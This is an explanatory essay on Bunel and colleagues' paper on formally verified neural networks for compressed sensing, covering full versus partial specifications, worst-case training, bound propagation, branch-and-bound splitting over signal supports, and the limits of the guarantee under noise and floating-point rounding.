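# "Verified Neural Compressed Sensing" by Bunel et al. and the formal verification of neural networks beyond classifiers

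## What does it mean to prove a neural network correct?

Formal verification of neural networks uses algorithms to prove that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set, whereas testing only measures how often the network is right on a sample. But a proof establishes only the stated property, and for most of the field's history the properties proved have been much weaker than "the network gives the right answer".

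*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* trains small neural networks to reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements, then uses an automated verifier to prove that the networks make no mistakes on a precisely defined class of signals. Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, M. Pawan Kumar and Robert Stanforth of Google DeepMind, and Alessandro De Palma of Inria and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, posted the paper in May 2024. They present the networks as the first, to their knowledge, with an automatic proof of correctness for a precise computational task. The paper seems to have remained a preprint, since neither dblp's *Rudy Bunel* page, last updated in November 2025, nor ML Anthology's *Bunel, Rudy* page lists a journal or conference version.

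### Partial and full specifications

To prove a neural network f correct is to show that, for every input x in a set P, the output f(x) lies in a set Q of acceptable outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write this as an implication, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an x in P whose output falls outside Q, and report a proof once they can show that none exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that pass a positive number through and replace a negative one with zero), so no known method is fast on every such network.

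The pair of P and Q is a specification, a statement of what the output must satisfy for every input in the set. Specifications vary widely in how much they require, as the examples in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) show. One requires a network to compute the maximum of its inputs, and another requires it to sort them. A weaker one requires only permutation invariance, meaning that shuffling the inputs must leave the output unchanged. The maximum is permutation invariant, but so are the minimum, the sum and the constant 7, so a network that always outputs 7 would satisfy this specification. A specification is *full* if a network can satisfy it only by giving the correct answer on every input in P, and *partial* if a network can satisfy it and still give wrong answers.

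Adversarial robustness, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes as the most studied property in the field, is only a partial specification of correctness. A classifier is robust at an input x, within radius δ, if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. Here P is a small box around x, and Q is the set of outputs for which that label wins. A network that labels every picture "3" is robust at every point, for any δ.

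The same problem occurs in more serious networks. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier was certified to keep the correct label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The researchers altered test images within that limit, trying to make people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand.

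The certificate was true throughout. It guaranteed that the network's label stayed constant within a box, but some boxes were big enough to contain pictures of two different digits. Shrinking the boxes would remove some of these errors but leave more pictures outside any guarantee. Finding a better measure of distance would not be easy either, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always respects the true labels is as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

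Engineers can also write specifications by hand, using their knowledge of the task. The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to replace the system's lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores each advisory, with the lowest score being best.

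Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the system's own aircraft, with the intruder moving at 960 feet per second or more and the system's own aircraft at 980 or more. "Clear of conflict" must then not have the lowest score, which would make it the network's advisory. All 42 networks tested passed, but the property rules out only one of five advisories in a small fraction of possible encounters, and it doesn't establish which of the other four is right. A network can also fail a property and still behave acceptably. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable because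 the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the advisories and the motion together under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that only flies straight. Their method usually took less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back in.

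Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that people verify into three kinds:

- *Geometric properties* concern the neighbourhood of known data points. Local robustness is one.
- *Hyper-properties* demand something of any input whatever, as global robustness does.
- *Domain-specific properties* rest on what the numbers mean, and ACAS Xu is the standard example.

This classification sorts properties by where they come from and how wide a range of inputs they cover, so it is separate from the distinction between partial and full specifications. None of their examples is a full specification. Global equivalence, which requires two networks to agree on every input, perhaps comes closest, but the second network may also be wrong.

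### The case for a mathematical task

Nobody knows how to write a full specification for image recognition. It would have to define exactly which pictures count as legitimate inputs, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that such a definition is usually missing. The common substitute is a union of small regions around the training examples. The specification would also need an exact rule for the right label of every legitimate picture, and anyone who had that rule could use it as the classifier. Combining partial specifications doesn't obviously produce a full one either, because, as Bunel and colleagues note, they conflict, and a network may have to give up some accuracy to become more robust or more fair.

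Their response is to change the task. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most prediction tasks have no exact definition of a right answer for every input, so a proof about a network on such a task can only be a proof of something partial.
2. Some mathematical and scientific problems do have an exact definition.
3. For those, the definition itself can serve as the specification. A network that provably satisfies it has solved the problem, and no question remains about whether the verified property was the one that mattered.

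The third step is sound, provided that P contains the inputs the network will receive in use. But P then has to cover the entire problem, whereas a robustness proof covers only a small box around one picture, so the verifier has correspondingly more work to do.

Neural networks had been used in provably correct computation before 2024, and "Verified Neural Compressed Sensing" distinguishes its contribution from that earlier work. Some systems put a network inside a conventional solver, such as a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If the network only suggests where to look next and the solver does the reasoning, a bad suggestion can slow the solver but cannot produce a wrong answer. The guarantee therefore covers the solver and holds however bad the network is.

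Search systems get their correctness differently. AlphaTensor, a 2022 system that found new ways of multiplying matrices, plays a game in which every successfully finished round produces a valid algorithm. AlphaDev (2023) searches for short sorting routines made of machine instructions. Both systems produce ordinary algorithms, whose correctness Bunel and colleagues attribute to modelling choices built into the learning process. Their own training can produce either a correct or an incorrect network, so they need a verifier to check the result.

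People have also written proofs by hand for particular neural methods. A prominent example in compressed sensing is the 2017 work of Ashish Bora and colleagues. Kamath, Karmalkar and Price explain that this line of work assumes a generative model (a network that turns a short list of numbers into a signal) could have produced the signal, rather than assuming that the signal has few non-zero entries. The proof is specific to the method, and Bunel and colleagues also object that its guarantee assumes exact solutions to NP-hard optimisation problems.

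### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing recovers a signal with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. It is useful where taking many measurements is impractical, as in medical imaging. The signal x is a list of n numbers, and each of the m measurements is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights for each measurement form one row of the sensing matrix A, so the measurements are y = Ax. Because m is smaller than n, there are more unknowns than equations, so if any signal fits y, infinitely many do.

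Sparsity can make the solution unique. If every set of 2l columns of A is linearly independent, at most one signal with l or fewer non-zero entries can fit the measurements y. If two different signals of this kind both fit y, their difference would be a non-zero vector with at most 2l non-zero entries, and A would send it to zero. The linear independence of the columns rules this out.

For example, suppose n = 3, m = 2 and l = 1, and the columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No column is a multiple of another, so the measurements always determine a signal with one non-zero entry. The measurements (0.4, 0.4) fit the signal (0, 0, 1), the signal (0.4, 0.4, 0) and every other point on the line through them, but only (0, 0, 1) has a single non-zero entry.

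The direct way to find the sparse answer is to search, among all signals that match y, for the one with the fewest non-zero entries. One method is to try every possible support (the set of positions where a signal is non-zero), but there are already 2,118,760 of them for n = 50 and l = 5. The problem is NP-hard in general. Suppose each column of A uses ones to mark three items from a collection, and every entry of y is one. A signal with a third as many non-zero entries as there are items can match y only if the chosen triples cover every item exactly once. Deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-complete.

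Basis pursuit, the classical way around this, replaces the number of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values. Unlike the number of non-zero entries, which jumps as soon as an entry leaves zero, the sum changes gradually. It is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. Splitting each entry into a positive and a negative part turns the task into a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others found conditions on A under which the replacement still gives the sparsest signal.

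Basis pursuit fails on the toy matrix. The true signal (0, 0, 1) has an absolute sum of 1, but basis pursuit returns (0.4, 0.4, 0), a wrong signal that fits the same measurements and has a sum of only 0.8. Bunel and colleagues also object to the labour involved. Each variation on the problem, such as one in which some measurements reveal only whether a value exceeds a threshold, needs its own relaxation and an expert to prove that the relaxation works.

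### The signal class and the task

Bunel and colleagues assume more about the signals than basis pursuit does. Their signals have exactly l non-zero entries, with l known in advance, and each non-zero entry lies between ε and 1, for a fixed ε > 0. The lower limit excludes values between zero and ε, which makes the set of permitted signals non-convex, so basis pursuit cannot use the limit directly. A network can easily use it, because the training examples only have to respect it. The limit also helps with the proof. Without it, two signals with different supports could produce measurements that are arbitrarily close together, and a network, whose outputs vary continuously with its inputs, would have to separate them by a vanishing margin.

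The task is to output the support. The network takes y and returns n numbers, one for each position, and a positive number means the position belongs to the support. Recovering the entries themselves is then routine and means solving a linear system with l unknowns. I think this choice suits verification because a network can answer n yes-or-no questions exactly right, while one that returned real-valued entries could hardly avoid small errors. The full specification is that, for every signal x in the class and every position i, output i is positive if x_i is non-zero and negative if x_i is zero.

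For the toy matrix with ε = 0.5, a simple network meets this specification. It takes the measurements y₁ and y₂ and outputs y₁ − y₂ − 0.1, y₂ − y₁ − 0.1 and min(y₁, y₂) − 0.1, where the minimum can be computed with a single ReLU. If the signal has the value a in the third position, the measurements are (0.4a, 0.4a) and the outputs are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4a − 0.1. Since a is at least 0.5, the last output is at least 0.1, so all three signs are correct. If a is in the first position, the measurements are (a, 0) and the outputs are a − 0.1, −a − 0.1 and −0.1, which also have the correct signs. The second position follows by symmetry. These cases cover every signal in the class, including the one that defeats basis pursuit. For a trained network and two million supports, the same check has to be done by computer.

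## How does the paper train a network and prove its answers right?

Bunel and colleagues train the network and verify it in separate steps. Training adjusts the network's weights on the hardest signals a search can find, so it guarantees nothing about the signals the search misses. The verifier then takes the finished weights and tries to prove that the network's answers are right for every signal in the class, without relying on how the weights were trained.

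### The network

Verification can handle only much smaller networks than training can, so Bunel and colleagues chose a simple design. The network multiplies each measurement by several fixed constants and joins the results into one long vector. Several fully connected ReLU layers follow, each with a skip connection (a direct link to that vector). A final layer outputs n numbers, called logits, whose signs give the support.

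The scaled copies add no information to the measurements, and a fully connected layer could do the scaling itself, so any benefit must come from making training easier. Bunel and colleagues found the skip connections critical to correctness in all but the easiest settings.

The network uses ReLUs because they make it piecewise linear, which lets a verifier express the search for a wrong answer as a mixed integer linear program (a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). The verifier then tries to solve this program with branch and bound.

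### Training on the worst signal

Let z_i(x) be the logit for position i when the signal is x, and let s_i(x) be 1 if position i is in the support and 0 if it isn't. The training loss is the mean binary cross-entropy:

L(x) = (1/n) Σ_i [ log(1 + e^{z_i(x)}) − s_i(x) · z_i(x) ]

For a position in the support, the term in brackets equals log(1 + e^{−z_i(x)}), which is close to zero when the logit is large and positive and grows steadily as the logit becomes more negative. For a position outside the support, the sign of the logit is reversed.

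Ordinary training would minimise the average loss over random signals. But a single wrong answer anywhere in the class defeats the proof, so Bunel and colleagues aim at the worst case:

min over θ of [ max over x in the class of L(x) + R(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and R is a penalty that makes the network easier to verify. Finding the worst signal exactly is a hard non-convex problem, so Bunel et al. approximate it in two ways. They noticed that the hardest signals tend to be corners of the class, where every non-zero entry is either ε or 1, so each training step draws one corner at random. For n = 50 and l = 5 there are about 68 million corners.

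Each step also runs AutoPGD, an attack algorithm from research on adversarial robustness. It starts from several random signals and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that increases the loss. These changes can take a signal out of the class, so the algorithm clips all values to between ε and 1, keeps the l largest and sets the others to zero. The step then updates the weights using either the random corner or the result of the attack, whichever has the higher loss.

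The same procedure can learn the sensing matrix A. Taking measurements is another matrix multiplication, so training can adjust the entries of A along with the network's weights. This is an option only when engineers can choose A, not when a physical instrument determines it. Bunel and colleagues expected a learned matrix to make verification easier, and their experiments supported this.

### Making the network easier to verify

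A network can be right on every signal and still be very hard to prove right. The penalty R addresses this. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues designed it for image classifiers in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) and called it IBP-R.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each neuron's value. Suppose the number entering a ReLU lies between a and b. If a and b are both positive or both negative, the ReLU is *stable*, so it acts as a linear function over the whole input set and a verifier can represent it exactly. If a is negative and b is positive, the ReLU is *ambiguous*, and the verifier has to enclose its bent graph in a convex shape. The tightest such shape is a triangle with corners at (a, 0), (0, 0) and (b, b), whose area is ½·|a|·b.

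IBP-R sums these areas over all the ReLUs and includes the total in the training loss. A ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 3 adds 1.5. If the range shifts to −0.1 to 3.9, the ReLU adds only 0.195, and at 0 to 4 it adds nothing. Training therefore tends to produce ReLUs that are stable or nearly so.

In the 2022 experiments, the attacks used during training also covered a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be verified, so that the network would be right by a margin. In the compressed sensing version, the attacks cover only signals in the class itself. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, De Palma and colleagues proved that their networks classified an average of 61.97% of the images correctly under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel, while an average of 66.39% were still classified correctly under the attacks. For the difference, about 4% of the images, they had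 neither a proof nor a counterexample. Such a gap is acceptable when the result is a percentage of images, but not when the goal is to prove a full specification.

### The properties to prove

For each position i, the full specification comes down to two properties, which must hold for every signal x in the class:

- if x_i is at least ε, then z_i(x) > 0;
- if x_i = 0, then z_i(x) < 0.

For n = 50, that makes 100 properties. They refer to signals rather than measurements because the class of signals has a short description, but the set of measurements it produces is complicated. The verifier treats A as the network's first layer.

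A positive lower bound on z_i over all signals with x_i ≥ ε is enough to prove the first property. The second needs a negative upper bound.

### Bound propagation

Intervals alone often give bounds that are too loose. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs, a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5. Both a and b range from 0 to 4, so interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −8. Reaching −8 would require a and b to both be 4 at once, but one of them is always zero.

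Linear bounds keep track of such relationships. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a method called CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended it to networks of any structure, and the compressed sensing verifier uses their backward version:

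1. Write the output as a linear function of the last layer of ReLUs.
2. Replace each ambiguous ReLU with a straight line. For a lower bound on the output, use a line below the ReLU if its coefficient is positive and a line above it if the coefficient is negative.
3. Repeat for each earlier layer, until only a linear function of the input remains.

In the toy network, the input to each ReLU ranges from −4 to 4, so the line above it is (input + 4)/2. This gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x₁ and x₂, which leaves a + b ≤ 4 and therefore y ≥ −4. This proves the property, and here −4 is also the exact minimum.

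The straight lines depend on the range of each ReLU's input. The verifier can find these ranges by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers, treating each neuron in turn as the output. Xu and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that the final linear functions bound the output on every input in the set.

### Minimising over sparse signals

The verifier must now minimize a linear function of the signal over the class. Bunel and colleagues compute the exact minimum without handling each support separately, which would mean millions of cases. An entry in the support lies between ε and 1, so the least it can contribute is εc if its coefficient c is positive and c if c is negative. Entries outside the support contribute nothing. The algorithm computes this smallest contribution for every position and adds up the l lowest, in time proportional to n.

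Take n = 4, l = 2 and ε = 0.5, and suppose the verifier wants to prove that logit 1 is positive whenever x₁ is non-zero. Bound propagation has produced this lower bound on the logit:

2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 0.5x₄ + 0.2

The first entry is at least 0.5, so its term is at least 1. Exactly one other entry is non-zero, and the worst case is x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1, which subtracts 1. The minimum is therefore 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the property holds. A verifier that treated the other three entries as independent numbers between 0 and 1 would set all of them to 1 and get 1 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −1.3, which is too low to prove the property.

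Since 2020, verifiers had used a similar rule for few-pixel attacks, in which an attacker may change any t pixels of an image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, point out that the minimum of a linear function over such a set equals its minimum over the set's convex hull, which also contains every weighted average of the set's members. This also holds for sparse signals. The minimisation is therefore exact, but a bound that holds for the whole class must also hold for averages of signals with different supports, which are usually outside the class.

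This can make a proof in one step impossible. Take the toy matrix from the previous section, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), one non-zero entry and ε = 0.5. The signals (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) both require a negative third logit. Their average, (0.25, 0.25, 0), isn't in the class, and its measurements are (0.25, 0.25). The permitted signal (0, 0, 0.625) has the same measurements, and it requires a positive third logit. A correct network must therefore give the average a positive third logit, so no upper bound that covers the average can be below zero. The property is true, but the verifier can't prove it without dividing up the class.

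The example also shows why the IBP-R penalty must not be too strong. If every ReLU were stable, each logit would be a linear function of the measurements, so a logit that is negative for two signals would also be negative for their average.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the standard way to divide up such a problem. The verifier computes a bound over the whole input set, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the set and tries again on each piece. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several existing verifiers, including Reluplex, were versions of this procedure that differed in how they computed bounds, what they split and which piece they examined next. On the ACAS collision-avoidance networks, the paper's best method, which combined the better choices, settled 98.4% of the properties within an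 hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours.

A verifier can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. Splitting a ReLU creates two cases, one where its input is at most zero and one where its input is at least zero, and the ReLU is linear in each. Splitting inputs often worked badly on large networks with many inputs, so the 2020 paper developed a better way to choose which ReLU to split. Verifiers for adversarial robustness now mostly split ReLUs.

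For compressed sensing, Bunel and colleagues went back to splitting inputs. They took a network with n = 50 and m = 30, chose one of the "positive logit" properties, and generated 5,000 random pieces of the signal class by forcing some entries to be zero and others to be non-zero. The fewer supports a piece allowed, the tighter its bound tended to be. This fits the problem with averages, since the bound has fewer supports to cover. Input splitting also means each bound takes less computation. Splitting a ReLU adds a constraint that cuts across the signal class, and the verifier must optimise extra variables to account for it. Fixing which entries of the signal are zero leaves a set that the simple minimisation above can still handle.

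### Choosing the next position

The obvious way to split the signals, by whether a given position is in the support, divides the supports very unevenly. Of the 2,118,760 supports for n = 50 and l = 5, 211,876 include the position and 1,906,884 don't, a ratio of 1 to 9. (The paper prints these counts as about 2.1·10⁹, 2.1·10⁶ and 1.9·10⁹, which would make the ratio roughly 1 to 900.) Excluding a position leaves 90% of the supports to check, so the verifier may have to exclude many positions in a row before its bounds improve much.

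Bunel and colleagues instead split the signal class by which position comes next in the support. Each piece has a list of positions known to be in the support and an index j up to which every position is settled. To split a piece, the verifier creates one new piece for each possible next position k after j, with every unlisted position before k set to zero. For n = 4 and l = 2, the first position in the support can be 1, 2 or 3, and the resulting pieces contain three, two and one supports respectively.

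Every split therefore adds a position to the support. When the verifier is proving that logit i is positive, position i is in the support from the start, so with l = 5 four more splits fix the whole support. Going that far rarely helps if the bounds become tight earlier. If fixing two more positions were always enough, the verifier would need at most 1 + 49 + 1,176 = 1,226 bounds to cover all 211,876 supports.

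One drawback of the rule is that it takes the positions in numerical order, ignoring any information in the bounds about which position would be most useful to settle. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies another. When the verifier proves the property for signals that include position 3, the proof also assumes that positions 1 and 2 are zero, so it doesn't cover signals that include both positions 1 and 3. If the proof covered all signals that include position 3, the verifier could skip every later piece that included that position. The extra zeros do make each bound slightly tighter.

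Deng and colleagues' verifier, built for few-pixel attacks, leaves out this assumption and can also use larger sets of positions that each cover many cases at once. On one digit classifier, with up to five changed pixels, it verified 61 of 70 images, compared with 49 for a version that could only add one position at a time. This suggests that the compressed sensing rule could be improved, although they didn't test their method on that problem.

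### The complete procedure

To prove that logit i is positive whenever x_i is non-zero, the verifier starts a list with a single piece, containing all the signals in the class with x_i ≥ ε. It then repeats these steps:

1. Remove a piece from the list and compute a lower bound on logit i over it.
2. Pick a signal from the piece and run the network on it. If logit i is negative, stop and report the signal as a counterexample.
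3. If the lower bound is negative, split the piece and add the new pieces to the list. Otherwise the piece needs no more work.
4. If the list is empty, report a proof.

Strictly, step 3 should also split a piece whose bound is exactly zero, because the property requires a positive logit. The other kind of property works the same way, with x_i = 0 at the start and upper bounds instead of lower ones.

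Sometimes the bound is still too loose after the verifier has fixed all l positions of a support. The non-zero entries can each take any value from ε to 1, so the verifier picks the entry with the widest range and cuts that range in half, a rule from the 2017 paper. With ε = 0.5, the first cut splits the entry's range into 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1.

An empty list is a proof because splitting a piece loses no signals, and the verifier discards a piece only when a sound bound shows that the network is right on every signal in it. The signals picked in step 2 can reveal an error, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

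With exact arithmetic, the procedure must also finish eventually if the network is correct. Each support allows a closed box of signals, on which a correct network's logit stays above zero by some fixed margin, and the bounds approach the true values as the verifier splits the box into smaller pieces. But this could take a very long time, because in the worst case the verifier has to go through all 211,876 supports for a single "positive logit" property, or 1,906,884 for a "negative logit" one, and then start splitting the boxes.

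## What was proved, and how far does the guarantee reach?

Bunel and colleagues trained networks for signals of length 30, 40 and 50, with several numbers of measurements at each length. Every signal had five non-zero entries, each between 0.5 and 1. The verifier proved every property of every network, so each network satisfies the full specification for its own sensing matrix.

### How hard the proofs were

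Bunel and colleagues report that verifying a network took anywhere from seconds to hours. Some properties needed little or no splitting, while others needed a great deal. Proving that a logit is negative when its position is outside the support always took longer than proving that it is positive when the position is inside, probably because many more supports leave out a given position than include it. Verification time also increased with signal length.

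Having fewer measurements also made verification harder. All the networks for a given signal length had the same architecture, so their size can't explain this. Bunel and colleagues suggest, but didn't test separately, that the decoder has to be less linear when it has less information. If there were as many measurements as entries and A were invertible, the linear function (A⁻¹y)_i − ε/2 would have the right sign for every position i, and bound propagation would handle it exactly. With fewer measurements, the network would have to rely more on its ReLUs, and the straight lines that enclose them would make the bounds looser.

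Bunel et al. tested whether it helps to learn the sensing matrix along with the network, rather than use a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers that stays fixed during training. The verifier fully proved both kinds of network correct, but it was much faster with learned matrices, especially when there were few measurements. Learning the matrix allowed a stronger penalty for networks that are hard to verify.

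Another experiment mixed two kinds of measurement. The signals had 15 entries, and the network received five ordinary linear measurements and four binary ones, which show only whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Bunel and colleagues checked that the network couldn't solve this problem by ignoring the binary measurements. Training was the same as before, but the proof needed a different way of computing bounds and a different splitting rule. However small a set of signals is, if it straddles a threshold it includes signals with each binary reading, so splitting the signals might never produce a tight enough bound. The verifier split on intermediate values instead, including the binary readings. Each bound then required its own optimisation, and verification succeeded but was slow for such a small problem.

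According to its introduction, the paper also studies how the smallest non-zero entry affects training and verification, but the evaluation contains results only for ε = 0.5. This gap matters because a smaller ε would make different supports harder to tell apart.

### Basis pursuit and exhaustive search

Bunel and colleagues claim speed as the main advantage of a learned decoder. One of their networks for n = 50 found the support of a single signal in 0.27 milliseconds on a GPU or 2.1 milliseconds on a CPU, and a network can process many signals at once. They say traditional solvers take seconds, but they report no timings for them. Basis pursuit for n = 50 is a linear program with 100 variables, which modern software usually solves in milliseconds, so the advantage over basis pursuit is probably smaller than they suggest.

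They also compared the network's correctness with that of basis pursuit, for n = 30 and m = 15. They verified a network with a fixed sensing matrix A, then used a mixed integer program to search the same class of signals for one that basis pursuit gets wrong. The program found one, and they write that A times the true signal and A times the basis pursuit answer are more than 0.2 apart. That can't be right, because basis pursuit considers only signals that match the measurements, so this distance is always zero. Presumably they meant the distance between the two signals.

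Even a distance of 0.2 between the signals wouldn't show that basis pursuit fails to find the support, which is the network's task. Each true entry is either zero or at least 0.5. If every entry of the basis pursuit answer is off by less than 0.25, marking the entries above 0.25 gives exactly the right support.

The comparison is also uneven because basis pursuit uses neither l nor ε. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores ε. They say an expert could perhaps design a relaxation that takes ε into account, but their method is meant to avoid that work. Some failures would remain under any convex relaxation. On the toy matrix from the first section, basis pursuit returns (0.4, 0.4, 0) when the true signal is (0, 0, 1). This wrong answer is the average of (0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0), both permitted signals when ε = 0.5. Any convex set that contains all the permitted signals must therefore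 contain the wrong answer too, and minimising the sum of absolute values would still select it.

Exhaustive search is a stronger baseline. For n = 30 and l = 5 there are only 142,506 supports, so a program can try each one, find the values that best fit the measurements, and return the support that fits exactly. If every ten columns of A are linearly independent, only the true support fits. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* describes this kind of condition as reasonable when there are at least twice as many measurements as non-zero entries, and a Gaussian random matrix of that size satisfies it with probability 1. This decoder is provably correct without training or verification. It also works for negative entries and for entries smaller than ε.

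So at this size the network's advantage is speed. Testing one support takes very roughly a thousand arithmetic operations, so an ordinary computer should finish the whole search in well under a second, or perhaps a few seconds for the 2.1 million supports at n = 50. The network may be hundreds of times faster, and its advantage would be far greater on problems too big for exhaustive search, such as n = 100 and l = 10, which has about 17 trillion supports. But the verifier's worst case also grows with the number of supports, and the largest problem in the paper is small enough to search exhaustively.

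Bunel and colleagues make two arguments for accepting the computation that verification requires. The first is that users verify a network only once for a given problem, so the computation matters little to those who have many signals to decode and need each answer quickly. But any change to n, m, l or A requires training and verifying a new network, whereas the same basis pursuit program works for any A.

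Bunel et al. also argue that a new type of measurement requires only new training data and an adapted proof, while a traditional approach would need a new algorithm. The experiment with binary measurements partly supports this, although the proof needed more than a minor adjustment. Exhaustive search would also adapt easily. A vector with 15 entries has at most 6,435 supports of any one size, and a small linear program can check whether any permitted values on a given support match the measurements.

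### Conditions on the guarantee

The abstract of the paper promises networks that provably solve the task "with no caveats". That is fair for the task as Bunel and colleagues define it, but the definition is narrow:

- The guarantee holds for one sensing matrix.
- The signal must have exactly l non-zero entries. For a network with l = 5, the proof doesn't cover signals with four, although they are sparser.
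- Each non-zero entry must lie between ε and 1. With ε = 0.5 this rules out negative entries, and the largest entry can be at most twice the smallest non-zero one.
- The measurements must be exact.

Many real signals are only approximately sparse, with a lot of small entries where the definition requires zeros. The proof doesn't cover them either.

Within these limits, a successful proof also shows that measurements taken with the sensing matrix always determine a permitted signal's support. If two permitted signals with different supports had the same measurements, the network would give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. An exhaustive search over permitted signals would therefore also be correct in every setting the paper verifies, including the one with binary measurements.

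The proof doesn't show that the measurements determine the values of the entries. Suppose A has the columns (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), with l = 2 and ε = 0.5. Every pair of positions produces measurements that no other pair can produce, so a decoder can always find the support. But the signals (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.6, 0) both give the measurements (2.5, 0). Recovering the values also requires the columns in the support to be linearly independent. A Gaussian random matrix satisfies this with probability 1 if m is at least l. For a learned matrix, someone would have to check each support, which takes little computation at these sizes.

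### Noise

Physical instruments never measure exactly, but when all the measurements are linear, the proof implies some tolerance to noise because the network's outputs vary continuously with its inputs. Suppose every logit stays at least γ away from zero over the whole signal class, and a change of size d in the measurements moves each logit by at most Kd. Then any noise smaller than γ/K leaves all the signs correct. A correct network always has some positive γ because the signal class is closed and bounded.

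For example, the outputs of the small hand-built network from the first section depend only on the difference and the minimum of the two measurements, and are always at least 0.1 away from zero. If each measurement is off by less than 0.05, the outputs move by less than 0.1, so the support is still correct.

Bunel and colleagues report neither γ nor K for their networks, so the tolerance could be useful or negligible. The verifier already comes close to computing γ, since the weakest bound among its final pieces is a guaranteed margin. The specification could also include noise as an extra verifier input for each measurement, with a small range around zero. The proof would then cover a stated amount of noise, provided the networks are robust enough to pass.

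Binary measurements are different. If a weighted sum lies exactly at its threshold, the slightest noise can flip the reading, so continuity guarantees nothing.

A human proof can deal with noise directly, as Colbrook, Antun and Hansen show in *On the existence of stable and accurate neural networks for image reconstruction*. An algorithm constructs each of their networks from the sensing matrix and the desired number of layers, without training. Their theorem covers certain randomly chosen measurements, including the kind that MRI scanners take, and holds with high probability over that choice. It limits the reconstruction error to a constant times the sum of three quantities: the image's distance from being sparse, the size of the noise, and a term that shrinks as the network gets deeper.

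Colbrook and colleagues also searched for the small changes to an image that would do the most damage. These changes completely deformed the output of AUTOMAP, a trained network for MRI reconstruction, while the constructed network's errors stayed about as large as the changes. Their guarantee covers noisy and approximately sparse images, which the compressed sensing proof doesn't. But it only limits the size of the error, whereas the verified networks find the support exactly.

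### Rounding

The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. The rounding means that the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The order in which a computer sums a neuron's inputs can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many signals it processes at once, and can even vary between runs.

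In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in real arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. This applies to bound propagation, and therefore to branch and bound methods that rely on it. Every verifier they tested failed on at least some of the networks they designed to exploit the difference between real and deployed arithmetic. They conclude that bound propagation would be sound for a deployed network if the machine always performed the same operations in the same order, and the verifier used that order and the machine's precision and rounding rules.

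Bunel and colleagues don't discuss rounding, so their proofs are best read as statements about the networks as computed in exact real arithmetic. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding could undermine such a proof both when the network runs and when the verifier computes its bounds.

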